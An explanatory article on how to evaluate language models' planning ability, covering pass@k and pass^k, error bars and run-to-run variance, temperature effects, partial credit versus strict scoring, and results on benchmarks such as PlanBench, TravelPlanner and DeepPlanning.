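Training can make a model succeed more often without widening the range of tasks it can solve. The Thinkingbox team trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on similar tasks, and its pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions and found no statistically clear difference in pass@5 or pass@20. Most of the gain came from tasks that the original model could already solve some of the time. A rise in pass@1 alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to solve new kinds of task.

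### Which measure suits a planning problem

Pass@k is a suitable measure when a checker can pick out a valid plan from several attempts. Plans are easy to check, so a user can ask for five, run the checker on each and keep one that passes. The erratic model would then be much better than the steady model, producing at least one valid plan on 97% of instances compared with 50%.

Making use of a high pass@k requires someone to have written every hard constraint in a form that a program can test. A person who asks a chatbot to plan a weekend trip hasn't done that. A company that has could often give the same constraints to a solver instead of a language model, so it may have little need for a high pass@k.

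Pass^k is appropriate when people will use every plan without checking it. Suppose a travel site sends a model's itineraries straight to customers, and five customers ask for the same trip. Pass^5 estimates the probability that all five get a valid plan. The steady model is now better, because it gives all five customers a valid plan for half of all trips, while the erratic model almost always gives at least one customer an invalid plan.

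The pass^k score measures repeated attempts at one instance, such as the same trip. If five customers ask for five different trips, each drawn at random from the kind in the benchmark, the probability that all five plans are valid is pass@1 to the fifth power, which is about 3% for both the steady and the erratic model. Pass@1 is also the right measure for someone who needs a single plan and will use it unchecked.

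### How wide is the error bar?

Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 200 instances, as many as the planning benchmark ConstraintBench contains, and 130 plans pass. The score is 65%. Its standard error, the typical distance between such a score and the true value, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{200}} \approx 0.034$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, to each side of the score, so it runs from 58% to 72%. With 20 instances, it extends about 21 points to each side, so a score of 65% is compatible both with a model that fails more than half the time and with one that succeeds on five instances out of six.

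This calculation assumes that scores from repeated tests would follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the resulting intervals are usually much too narrow on small benchmarks. The problem is worst when a model gets a perfect score. If it passes 20 of 20 instances, the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet a model with a true pass@1 of 86% would still pass all 20 about 5% of the time. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 84% to 100% for the same result. Bowyer and colleagues put the limit at "a few hundred datapoints" in their title, so even 200 instances is borderline.

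The error comes from two sources. One is the choice of instances, since another 200 might have been easier or harder. The other is the randomness of the runs, since the model might have passed different instances on another day. Milletarì and Kundu separate them in a formula that they credit to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an earlier call for error bars on tests of language models. For $M$ instances with $n$ attempts at each, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is

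$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{n}\right)$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\rho$ across instances, and $\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]$ is the variance of a single attempt's outcome, averaged over instances. Adding instances shrinks both terms, but adding attempts per instance shrinks only the second.

The steady and erratic models are the two extreme cases. With one attempt at each of 200 instances, both have an interval of about ±7 points. With 20 attempts at each instance, the erratic model's interval narrows to ±1.5 points, because all its uncertainty came from variation between runs. The extra 3,800 attempts don't narrow the steady model's interval, because that model gets the same result every time it attempts a given instance.

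Thinkingbox shows the same pattern in real data. With a single attempt at each of the 507 tasks, Claude Opus 5's score would have had an interval of about ±4.1 points. With 20 attempts per task, the published interval is still ±3.7. Kimi-K3's results varied more between attempts at the same task, so repetition narrowed its interval more, from about ±4.3 to ±3.1.

A common mistake is to count each attempt at a task as a new task. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points, but pooling the 400 runs gave 2.5, about a third of the true figure. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a coding benchmark with 284 tasks and three trials of each, reports intervals that treat the trials as separate observations. GPT-5.4 scored 43.5% ± 3.3. It solved 29.2% of the tasks in all three trials, which implies that the tasks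 differ a lot in difficulty, and an interval that allowed for this would be closer to ±5.

The right interval depends on the question. A company that cares only about these 200 instances can ignore $\tau^2$, and can measure the model's pass@1 on them as precisely as it likes by running enough attempts. A claim about planning in general requires an interval that includes $\tau^2$. It also requires instances that resemble a random sample of the problems people actually have, and running more attempts can't correct for an unrepresentative set.

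Two models tested on the same instances are easier to compare than their separate intervals suggest, because the easy and hard cases are the same for both. Suppose one model passes 130 of 200 instances and the other passes 120, so that their intervals overlap heavily. If the first alone solved 12 instances and the second alone solved 2, the difference is fairly convincing, because 14 coin flips would split at least that unevenly only about 1% of the time. If the split was 40 to 30, chance would produce at least that gap more than a quarter of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a paper publishes only the two totals.

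### How much scores vary from run to run

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the second source of error directly on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests that a coding agent has to resolve. They tested three models, each with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each combination through the whole set ten times, for 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. A paper that compares one run before a change with one run after it could therefore report a gain of two or three points when nothing had improved.

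Differences between runs begin early. On one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. The model computes each token from the text before it, so a small difference can grow.

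One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, had a pass@1 of 34.4% with one of the agent programs, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had solved every task with the same probability, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%, so its chance of success must have differed widely between tasks. The standard deviation between its runs was 1.5 points. For a single run on 500 tasks, the standard error formula gives 2.1 points for the choice of tasks and the variation between runs combined, so the two contribute about equally to the variance.

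Small improvements take many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, a tester needs about 9 runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 for a one-point improvement. These numbers account only for randomness between runs on those 500 tasks, so they don't show whether an improvement would carry over to other tasks.

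It is hard to know how far these results apply to planning. Scores may vary less when a model writes a plan in one reply, because it gets no new information along the way, while an agent may take dozens of steps, each of which can send it in a new direction. But a single wrong start time makes a whole schedule invalid, so a small difference in the text can easily change the verdict. A tester can find out how much scores vary on a given benchmark by running it a few times.

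### What temperature 0 guarantees

Scores vary between runs even at temperature 0, a setting many testers use as if it made repeated runs unnecessary. At this setting, the software always picks the most likely next token, as in BANGLAPLAN, so *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the output as deterministic. But the ten runs of Qwen3-32B with one agent program at temperature 0 ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. None of the configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested gave the same score every time.

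The remaining variation comes from the hardware and software that run the model. Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on the type of chip, how the system divides the work and how many other requests it is processing. The tiny change usually has no effect, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks higher, and the two replies differ from that point on. Lowering the temperature to 0 did delay the first difference, moving the median position of the first differing token from 5 to 56 for DeepSWE-preview.

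Testing at temperature 0 can also change a model's pass@1 score. With the simpler of the two agent programs, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2, a larger model, scored about 64% at both of its temperature settings. Chen and colleagues found earlier that the best temperature depends on $k$. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature produces more varied attempts, which are more likely to include a success. A score at temperature 0 is therefore a poor guide for people who will use the model at its normal setting. Some models, such as OpenAI's o3-pro, don't let the user set the temperature.

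Returning the same plan every time would not make the model reliable. Every $\rho_i$ would be 0 or 1, so pass@1, pass@k and pass^k would all be equal. A high pass^k would then show only that the model produces valid plans repeatedly when the prompts are unchanged, and it might still produce an invalid plan if a problem were slightly reworded.

### Constraints are not attempts

The formula for pass@k works only if $n$ counts independent attempts. Jiang and colleagues describe a mistake in which $n$ is the number of unit tests for a single program and $c$ is the number it passes. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, although both programs are wrong and pass 40% of their tests. In simulated data, the mistake turned scores of 0 to 0.12 into scores of about 0.96 to 0.98. The simulation doesn't measure how many published scores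 contain the error.

In planning, the same mistake would be to count constraints. Plan Q for the van instance satisfies four of the five constraints and double-books the technician. With $n = 5$, $c = 4$ and $k = 2$, the formula gives

$$1 - \frac{\binom{1}{2}}{\binom{5}{2}} = 1 - \frac{0}{10} = 1$$

An invalid plan gets a perfect score here because any two of the five constraints include at least one that the plan satisfies. The model made one attempt, which failed, so the correct values are $n = 1$ and $c = 0$. Pass@2 can't be estimated from a single attempt.

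Jiang and colleagues call their corrected score "reliability@k", which could be mistaken for a measure of consistency. It is ordinary pass@k with $n$ as the number of attempts, so one success in five attempts is enough for a full score. The erratic model would score 97% by this measure at $k = 5$.

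## Should an almost valid plan earn partial credit?

Plan Q for the van instance satisfies four of the five constraints, but under pass@1 it scores zero, the same as a blank reply. Whether that is fair depends on how the plan is used. If a company follows it unchanged, the technician has two jobs at once, and satisfying the other four constraints doesn't help. If a dispatcher checks the plan first, they can fix it by moving one task.

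The travel benchmark *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for strict scoring because "feasibility is a conjunction", meaning that a plan must meet every requirement to be usable. An average gives a plan credit for what it gets right even when one fault makes it unusable. A trip with real hotels and a correct budget is still impossible if the second train leaves before the first arrives.

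The case against strict scoring is that it doesn't measure how many constraints an invalid plan breaks. A model that improves from ten broken constraints per plan to one still scores zero, and if most models score zero on a test, it can't rank those models.

### Three pass rates

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of score. A model plans a trip of three to seven days, and a program checks the plan against two classes of constraint. The first consists of eight commonsense rules that the user doesn't state, such as not inventing hotels and meeting a hotel's minimum stay. The second consists of the user's own demands, such as a budget or room type. Xie and colleagues call only the second class "hard constraints", but a plan must satisfy both to pass.

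Suppose a test produces $M$ plans, and plan $j$ keeps $h_j$ of the $m_j$ constraints of one class that apply to it. The micro rate is the share of constraints kept, and the macro rate is the share of plans that keep all of them:

$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_j h_j}{\sum_j m_j} \qquad\qquad \text{macro} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \mathbb{1}[h_j = m_j]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Plans P and Q together satisfy 7 of 10 constraints, but neither satisfies all of its own, so their micro rate is 70% and their macro rate is 0%. The final pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint in both classes. With one attempt per query, it estimates pass@1.

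The table gives results on the 1,000 test queries. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model on the task.

| Planner | Commonsense micro / macro | User's demands micro / macro | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search (2024) | 72.0% / 0% | 52.4% / 31.8% | 0% |
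| GPT-4-Turbo, searching for information (2024) | 63.3% / 2.0% | 10.5% / 5.5% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, given the information (2024) | 80.6% / 15.2% | 44.3% / 23.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5, searching (2025) | 81.0% / 23.4% | 75.4% / 71.1% | 21.2% |
| Trained Qwen2.5-7B, searching (2026) | 96.9% / 87.4% | 78.7% / 66.5% | 62.8% |

Greedy search, a simple program that tries to keep the cost down, satisfied 72% of the commonsense constraints and more of the user's demands than GPT-4-Turbo did, but it produced no valid plans. A micro rate therefore means little without a baseline. In the van instance, too, a plan chosen uniformly at random from the 7,200 ways to fill in the start times satisfies 48% of the constraints on average, although only 3 of the 7,200 are valid.

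GPT-5's commonsense micro rate is almost the same as the one GPT-4-Turbo reached with the information supplied, but GPT-5's final pass rate is nearly five times as high. This is partly because GPT-5 was much better at meeting the user's demands, which the commonsense rate doesn't measure.

A micro rate can fall even as the number of valid plans rises. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o revised its trips to fit the budget. The commonsense micro rate fell from 88.9% to 81.1%, but the final pass rate rose from 25% to 35%. The gain is weak evidence because all the final and macro rates in this comparison are multiples of five points, as they would be with only 20 trips, and a second table gives the unrevised plans a final pass rate of 20% instead of 25%.

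The strict standard is achievable. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model translate each query into code for a solver, and this method produced valid plans for 93.9% of the queries. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was given all the information and wrote the plans itself, reached 10.0%.

### How small error rates compound

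If a plan has $n$ constraints and satisfies each with probability $q$, independently of the others, it is valid with probability $q^n$. With $q = 0.99$ and 100 constraints, that is 37%. A schedule for 25 jobs on one machine has 300 pairs of jobs that must not overlap. With another 22 precedence constraints, the total is 322, and at the same $q$ only 4% of plans are valid. To get 90% valid plans at that size, the model could break only about one constraint in 3,000.

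A model's score can therefore drop steeply on larger instances even if the model handles each constraint as well as it does on smaller ones. Anyone claiming that a model gets worse at planning as problems grow has to exclude this explanation first, and the micro rate helps rule it out.

The 37% estimate assumes independent errors, but real errors are not independent. If plans have 100 constraints each and break 1% of them overall, the average is one broken constraint per plan. That could mean that every plan breaks exactly one and none is valid, or that one plan in 100 breaks all its constraints and the other 99 are valid. The true share of valid plans is higher than 37% when errors cluster in the same plans.

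Errors are likely to cluster in the same plans because some instances are harder than others and one mistake can break several constraints at once, as B's early start does in plan P. But constraints can also conflict, as when the only hotel within the budget requires too long a stay. Each plan may then satisfy one constraint only by breaking another, which spreads errors across more plans and makes the estimate that assumes independence too high.

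In TravelPlanner, failures seem to cluster in the same plans. If GPT-5's results on the two classes of constraint were independent, its final pass rate would be $0.234 \times 0.711$, or 16.6%, but the measured rate is 21.2%. About 91% of the plans that passed on common sense also met all the user's demands, compared with 71% of plans overall. Xie and colleagues also report how often GPT-4-Turbo met each of the eight commonsense constraints when it was supplied with the information. Multiplying those rates at each difficulty level and averaging the results gives about 12%, a little below the measured 15.2% of plans that met all eight.

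The micro rate is not a reliable way to estimate the macro rate. Raising 0.806 to the eighth power gives 18%, which is too high because the eight constraints are not equally difficult. Over 99% of GPT-4-Turbo's plans had a reasonable route between cities, but only about a third met the minimum stay requirement. The macro rate can't exceed the rate on the hardest constraint, however high the average is.

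### The same average with different failures

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines partial credit with all-or-nothing scoring for travel plans. Each of its 120 travel tasks, written in both Chinese and English, requires a schedule accurate to the minute and a full list of costs. The commonsense score covers 21 checks in eight groups, such as opening hours and the cost calculation, and a plan earns one eighth of a point for each group in which it passes every check. The personalized score is 1 if the plan meets all the user's requirements and 0 otherwise. The composite score is the average of the two, and case accuracy is the share of plans with a perfect score on both.

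GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, had a composite score of 85.8% and a case accuracy of 35.0%. Eight of the 25 model configurations had a case accuracy of 0.0%, with composite scores from 24.7% to 50.1%. The composite score ranks these eight, but it doesn't show whether any of them is close to producing a usable trip.

Claude Opus 4.6 was added to the leaderboard for Qwen's *DeepPlanning* in March 2026, and the two measures now rank different models first on travel planning.

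| Model | Commonsense | Personalized | Composite | Case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 85.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1% | 80.3% | 83.2% | 61.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scores lower than GPT-5.2 on all three graded measures but produces far more valid plans. If all failures were independent, case accuracy would be about 31% for GPT-5.2 and 24% for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate is close for GPT-5.2 but 37 points too low for Claude Opus 4.6, so Claude's failures must be heavily concentrated in a subset of cases.

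The averages also put bounds on how many commonsense groups the failing plans failed. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 1.11 of the eight groups per plan, and at most 38.5% of its plans had any failure, so those plans failed at least 2.9 groups on average. GPT-5.2 failed 0.92 groups per plan. At least 48% of its plans failed a commonsense group, since 65% were imperfect and only 16.7% missed a personal requirement, so those plans failed at most 1.9 groups on average. GPT-5.2 produced more near misses, while Claude Opus 4.6 usually got everything right or failed several groups. A small number of replies that failed completely could account for much of this difference, but the published averages can't confirm or exclude that.

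The shopping tasks ask for the best possible cart under a budget and coupon rules. The match score is the share of the correct products that are in the cart. By this definition, extra products aren't penalized, so a cart with everything in the shop would score 100%. Case accuracy requires exactly the right cart. After Qwen corrected some of the answers in March, GPT-5.2 had a match score of 88.4% and a case accuracy of 61.4%. The gap was similar in *PlanningBench* (2026), where GPT-5.4 passed 92% of the checks on average but passed all of them on only 63% of instances.

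### How far is a plan from being valid?

The share of constraints satisfied also depends on how the tester counts them. For the 25 jobs on one machine, the rule against overlaps can be counted as one capacity constraint or as 300 constraints, one for each pair of jobs. If only one pair overlaps, the schedule satisfies none of its overlap constraints under the first count and 99.7% under the second. The violation rate changes with the count too, but the schedule is invalid under both.

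Another option is to measure how much of the plan someone would have to change. The distance to validity is the smallest number of start times that differ between the plan $s$ and any valid plan $s'$:

$$d(s) = \min_{s'\ \text{valid}} \bigl|\{\,i : s_i \ne s'_i\,\}\bigr|$$

Every valid plan for the van instance has A at 0, B at 3 and D at 5, with C at 0, 1 or 7. Plan R below, a new example, starts the van's first job an hour late, which delays everything that depends on that job.

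| Plan | A | B | C | D | Constraints kept | Start times to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 of 5 | 2 (B and D) |
| Q | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 (C) |
| R | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 of 5 | 3 (A, B and D) |

Plan P breaks two constraints. Moving B from 2 to 3 repairs both, but B then ends at 5 and D still starts at 4, so D has to move as well. Plan Q needs only one change, and it ranks above P on both constraints satisfied and correct start times. Plan R breaks only the deadline, so it satisfies as many constraints as Q, but three of its four start times are wrong. The number of broken constraints is therefore a poor guide to how much work a repair will take.

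Distance treats a one-hour shift the same as a one-week shift. It can also overstate the errors in R, which a dispatcher might see as a single mistake because all three tasks just need to start an hour earlier. Computing the distance requires finding the nearest valid plan, which can be as hard as solving the instance from scratch. If the instance has no valid plan, the distance is undefined.

### Which constraints are really hard?

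Strict scoring is only as reasonable as the constraints it enforces. In TravelPlanner, a whole plan fails if it includes the same restaurant twice, though many travelers would not mind. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people's ideas of common sense may differ.

TREK also requires plans to meet needs that the traveler never states. Each type of traveler, such as a family with children, has a list of facilities the plan should include. GPT-5.6 produced a perfect plan for 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks. It invented nothing on 94.9% of tasks and produced a workable timetable on 86.3%, but it missed an unstated need on 53.7% of the tasks that had one. Some of the trips that missed one were probably still bookable and pleasant enough. If so, it is better to report unstated needs separately, as soft constraints, than to give partial credit for everything.

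Qi and colleagues argue that their exact pass threshold hardly matters, because accepting 0.95 instead of 1 on every measure changes the verdict on at most one task per model. This is a weak test for near misses because several of the measures are pass or fail, and a trip with one badly timed visit out of ten scores 0.9. A plan that goes over budget reaches 0.95 only if it overspends by about 1.3% or less.

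### Choosing a measure

The final pass rate is the right measure for plans that people will use unchecked, provided that breaking any one of its constraints would really ruin a plan. When a person will correct each plan before using it, distance to validity is a better measure, though the time people need to make the corrections would be better still. Micro rates are useful for comparing models that almost never produce a valid plan and for finding out which constraints cause the failures, as long as the tester also reports a simple baseline's score.

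Partial credit has its clearest use in training. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which at first passed none of the TravelPlanner test queries. The model attempted each query eight times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average. Under all-or-nothing scoring, eight invalid plans all get zero, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing from them. All five training runs with that reward collapsed, and the final pass rate was 0.0%. When the reward also included the micro and macro rates, the final pass rate was 39.9%. The larger Qwen3-32B learned about equally well from either reward.

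However, a small model doesn't always need partial credit. Wu and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on examples of successful plans, which brought its final pass rate to 6.9%. Further training from that point raised the rate to 33.8% with all-or-nothing rewards and 33.1% with graded rewards. Partial credit seems to matter most when a model has no successes to learn from.

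## How often do current models produce a valid plan at the first attempt?

Blocksworld is a standard test problem in automated planning. A hand has to rearrange stacks of blocks on a table, holding one block at a time and lifting a block only if nothing is on top of it. Researchers at Arizona State University tested language models on such problems in a 2022 paper, *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*.

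*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) expanded that work into a larger benchmark. Its prompts explained the rules in English, gave one solved example and posed a new instance. GPT-4 wrote a valid plan for 206 of 600 Blocksworld instances (34.3%), and InstructGPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, did so for 41 (6.8%). In one instance, a yellow block was on an orange one, a red block was on a blue one, and the goal was to have the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 first moved the red block to the table, which took two unnecessary steps, but the plan still counted as valid.

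GPT-4 sometimes failed even when the prompt contained a correct plan. In one variant, the solved example was the same instance with its goal facts in a different order, so GPT-4 could have copied the plan. It got 76.8% of these right. In a 2024 position paper, several of the same researchers argued that language models can't plan on their own, though they can help other programs do it.

PlanBench is now close to solved. La Malfa and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash 50 problems from each of four PlanBench tasks and ran the test three times. Without tools, the model averaged about 97%. Its scores differed little between the tasks, which included Mystery Blocksworld, where unrelated words replace the names of actions and facts.

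The exact percentage is uncertain because GPT-5-mini graded these answers against reference plans, as it did for NATURAL PLAN. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the PlanBench scores varied by 6 to 10 points. It still rejected many answers, since GPT-5.4 scored only 7% to 49% on the four tasks.

### 360 new instances and three classical planners

PlanBench's Blocksworld instances have at most five blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps, so a high score there doesn't show whether a model can handle larger problems. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new instances, 45 in each of eight domains (types of problem) from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Their Blocksworld instances have 5 to 477 blocks. Each prompt contained the two PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model had one attempt per instance and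 no tools, and VAL checked every plan, so the share solved directly estimates pass@1.

Three classical planners, which are solvers for this kind of problem, served as a comparison. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per instance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most instances, 245 (68%). Scorpion Maidu solved 234, Gemini 3 Pro 233, DecStar 227, GPT-5 205 and LAMA 204. The open model DeepSeek-R1 solved 157, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Some valid plans were very long, including a 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 wrote for an elevator problem.

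The table shows how many of the 45 instances each system solved. In the "renamed" columns, random strings replace all the names in the problem.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restack blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
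| Floortile (paint a pattern on floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (carry passengers by elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (collect samples and images on a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (push boxes onto targets) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collect spanners and tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliver packages by vehicle) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
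| Total (of 360) | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, are roughly level on this mix of problems, and the model's lead depends on the choice of domains. The model is ahead in four domains, with its largest leads in Childsnack and Spanner, and the planner is ahead in the other four. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would solve 253 instances, more than any of the models did.

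The models did especially well where the same few actions repeat many times, as in Childsnack and Spanner. Blocksworld also has a simple method, which Gemini 3.1 Pro often used: put every block on the table, then build the stacks from the bottom up. This makes the plans longer than necessary but requires almost no search, so a model that keeps track of the blocks can handle hundreds of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was weakest in Sokoban, where the best planner also solved fewer than half the instances, and in Rovers, where Gemini solved 16 instances and LAMA solved 34.

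The planners used far less computing power than the language models. They ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds on the tasks they solved, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialized chips. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models consumed orders of magnitude more energy. Anyone who already has a problem written in PDDL would usually do better to start with a planner.

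### Do models depend on familiar names?

A model might solve these problems partly because words such as "truck" and "drive" are familiar from its training. PlanBench includes renamed versions of problems to test for this, and Corrêa and colleagues replaced the name of every action, fact and object with a random string. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, because the structure of the problem stays the same.

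Every model that had solved any instances with real names solved fewer with random ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer, Gemini 3 Pro 13% fewer (203, down from 233), GPT-5 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer (93, down from 157). GPT-4.1 went from 20 to none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport instances with random names than with real ones, but a difference of a few instances in a single domain means little, since each model had only one attempt at each instance.

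Random names don't fully disguise a problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro often named the domain in its written reasoning, for example when it inferred Sokoban from a grid with objects to push. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four. With random names, its score fell by seven instances in each group, from 104 to 97 where it identified the domain and from 141 to 134 where it didn't. If recognition had kept the score up, the score should have fallen less in the domains the model identified. This is good evidence that recall doesn't explain most of the result, although a model can draw on similar problems from its training without naming them.

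Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed instances and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Some of its failures on these instances may therefore come from the token limit and not from the loss of meaningful names.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* replaced the names in steps, using the same 40 small Blocksworld instances each time. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, wrote valid plans for 67.5% of the instances with the normal names, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40.0% with all replaced. It never declined to answer, but more of its actions were malformed or broke a precondition. The size of the drop is uncertain with only 40 instances, but the drop fits the pattern that weaker models depend more on familiar names.

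### Adding constraints to classical problems

*LexiCon* makes familiar problems harder by adding between one and ten constraints on what may happen during the plan. It uses five environments, including Blocksworld, Logistics and Sokoban. A constraint can require a fact to be true throughout the plan, at some point, or before or after another fact. Each added constraint has to rule out the original shortest plan while leaving the problem solvable. In one example, an agent can reach a red ball in four actions. With three added constraints, one of which keeps a green door locked, the shortest plan takes 14.

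OpenAI's o3 found a shortest plan for 76% of the Blocksworld instances with one added constraint. That share fell to 30% with three constraints, 26% with five, 10% with seven and 0% with ten. At ten constraints, most of the models failed to produce a valid plan of any length for most instances.

Compounding errors could account for much of this decline. If o3 had a constant 76% chance of satisfying each constraint, its scores after the first would be 44%, 25%, 15% and 6%. Each measured score is based on only 30 instances, too few to distinguish the measured scores from these calculated ones. The plans also get longer as constraints are added, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

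All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The newest, GPT-5, also did worse as the number of constraints rose, but the results don't show how models from late 2026 would do.

### The models of autumn 2026

Two tests from October and November 2026 cover newer models. Both use puzzles, require the whole plan in one answer and allow no tools. Neither includes Google's Gemini 4.

In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) tested models on four-by-four boards, where the model must slide numbered tiles into order through one empty cell. The shortest solutions took 10 to 40 moves. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved all 320 boards in all three trials, for a total of 960 attempts per model. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 83.5% of attempts and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 56.0%. On 80 further boards that needed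 50 or 60 moves, the same three models again made no mistakes, while Haiku 4.5 solved only 11.7%.

These boards are easier than sliding puzzles in general because each has a solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its destination. Many sliding puzzles require moving some tiles away first. The perfect scores also include plans that reach the goal in more moves than necessary, although the prompt asked for a shortest plan. Only 26.7% of Astra's plans, 24.0% of Fable 5's and 10.1% of Opus 5.5's were as short as possible.

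Scores were much lower in *Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which uses puzzles based on the video game Railbound. The model sees a picture of a board and must add pieces of track so that all the cars reach an engine in the right order without colliding. A simulator then runs the cars. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30.5% of 200 hard puzzles at the first attempt, and GPT-6 Astra solved 19.5%. None of the other seven models solved more than 2.5%. On 1,000 puzzles that were mostly easier, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 66.8% and GPT-6 Astra 59.6%.

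GPT-6.1 Sol gave the reference plan for 98.4% of BANGLAPLAN's solvable problems. Its lower score on the railway puzzles is probably due in part to the limit on track pieces. Each puzzle allows only as many pieces as the known solution with the fewest pieces, so a working layout that uses one more fails. This is close to requiring an optimal plan. Accepting only the shortest plans would also lower Astra's score on the sliding puzzles from 100% to 26.7%.

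The pictures seem to matter less. When Li and colleagues gave the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra an exact text version of the board on 180 puzzles, the model's first-attempt score rose only from 22.8% to 24.3%. They didn't try this with the stronger models.

### Instance size, reasoning budget and tools

Blocksworld scores from three of these tests show how misleading a percentage can be without the size of the instances.

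| Model | Test | Number of blocks | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Valmeekam and colleagues | at most 5 | 34.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* | at most 8 | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 | Corrêa and colleagues | 5 to 477 | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Corrêa and colleagues | 5 to 477 | 75.6% |

GPT-5 scores lower than Qwen 2.5-72B in the last column, but some of its problems needed plans of hundreds of steps, while half the problems in the set Qwen's were drawn from could be solved in four steps or fewer. Scores can also vary widely with difficulty within a single test. In *MindTopo* (2026), which tests reasoning about spatial relations such as knots and enclosures, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 82% of the planning episodes at the easy level and 18% at the hard level, so its overall planning average of 50% doesn't represent either level well.

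The reasoning budget is the amount of text a model may write while working out its answer. In the test by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, solved 20 instances, and GPT-5, released that August, solved 205. They think this is probably because OpenAI trained GPT-5 specifically for problems that require reasoning. Prompts can have a similar effect on older models. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), GPT-4o solved 57.5% of 40 tasks when asked directly for a plan and 77.5% when asked to reason step by step first. With step-by-step reasoning, it solved nine tasks that it had failed with the direct prompt and failed one that it had solved, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

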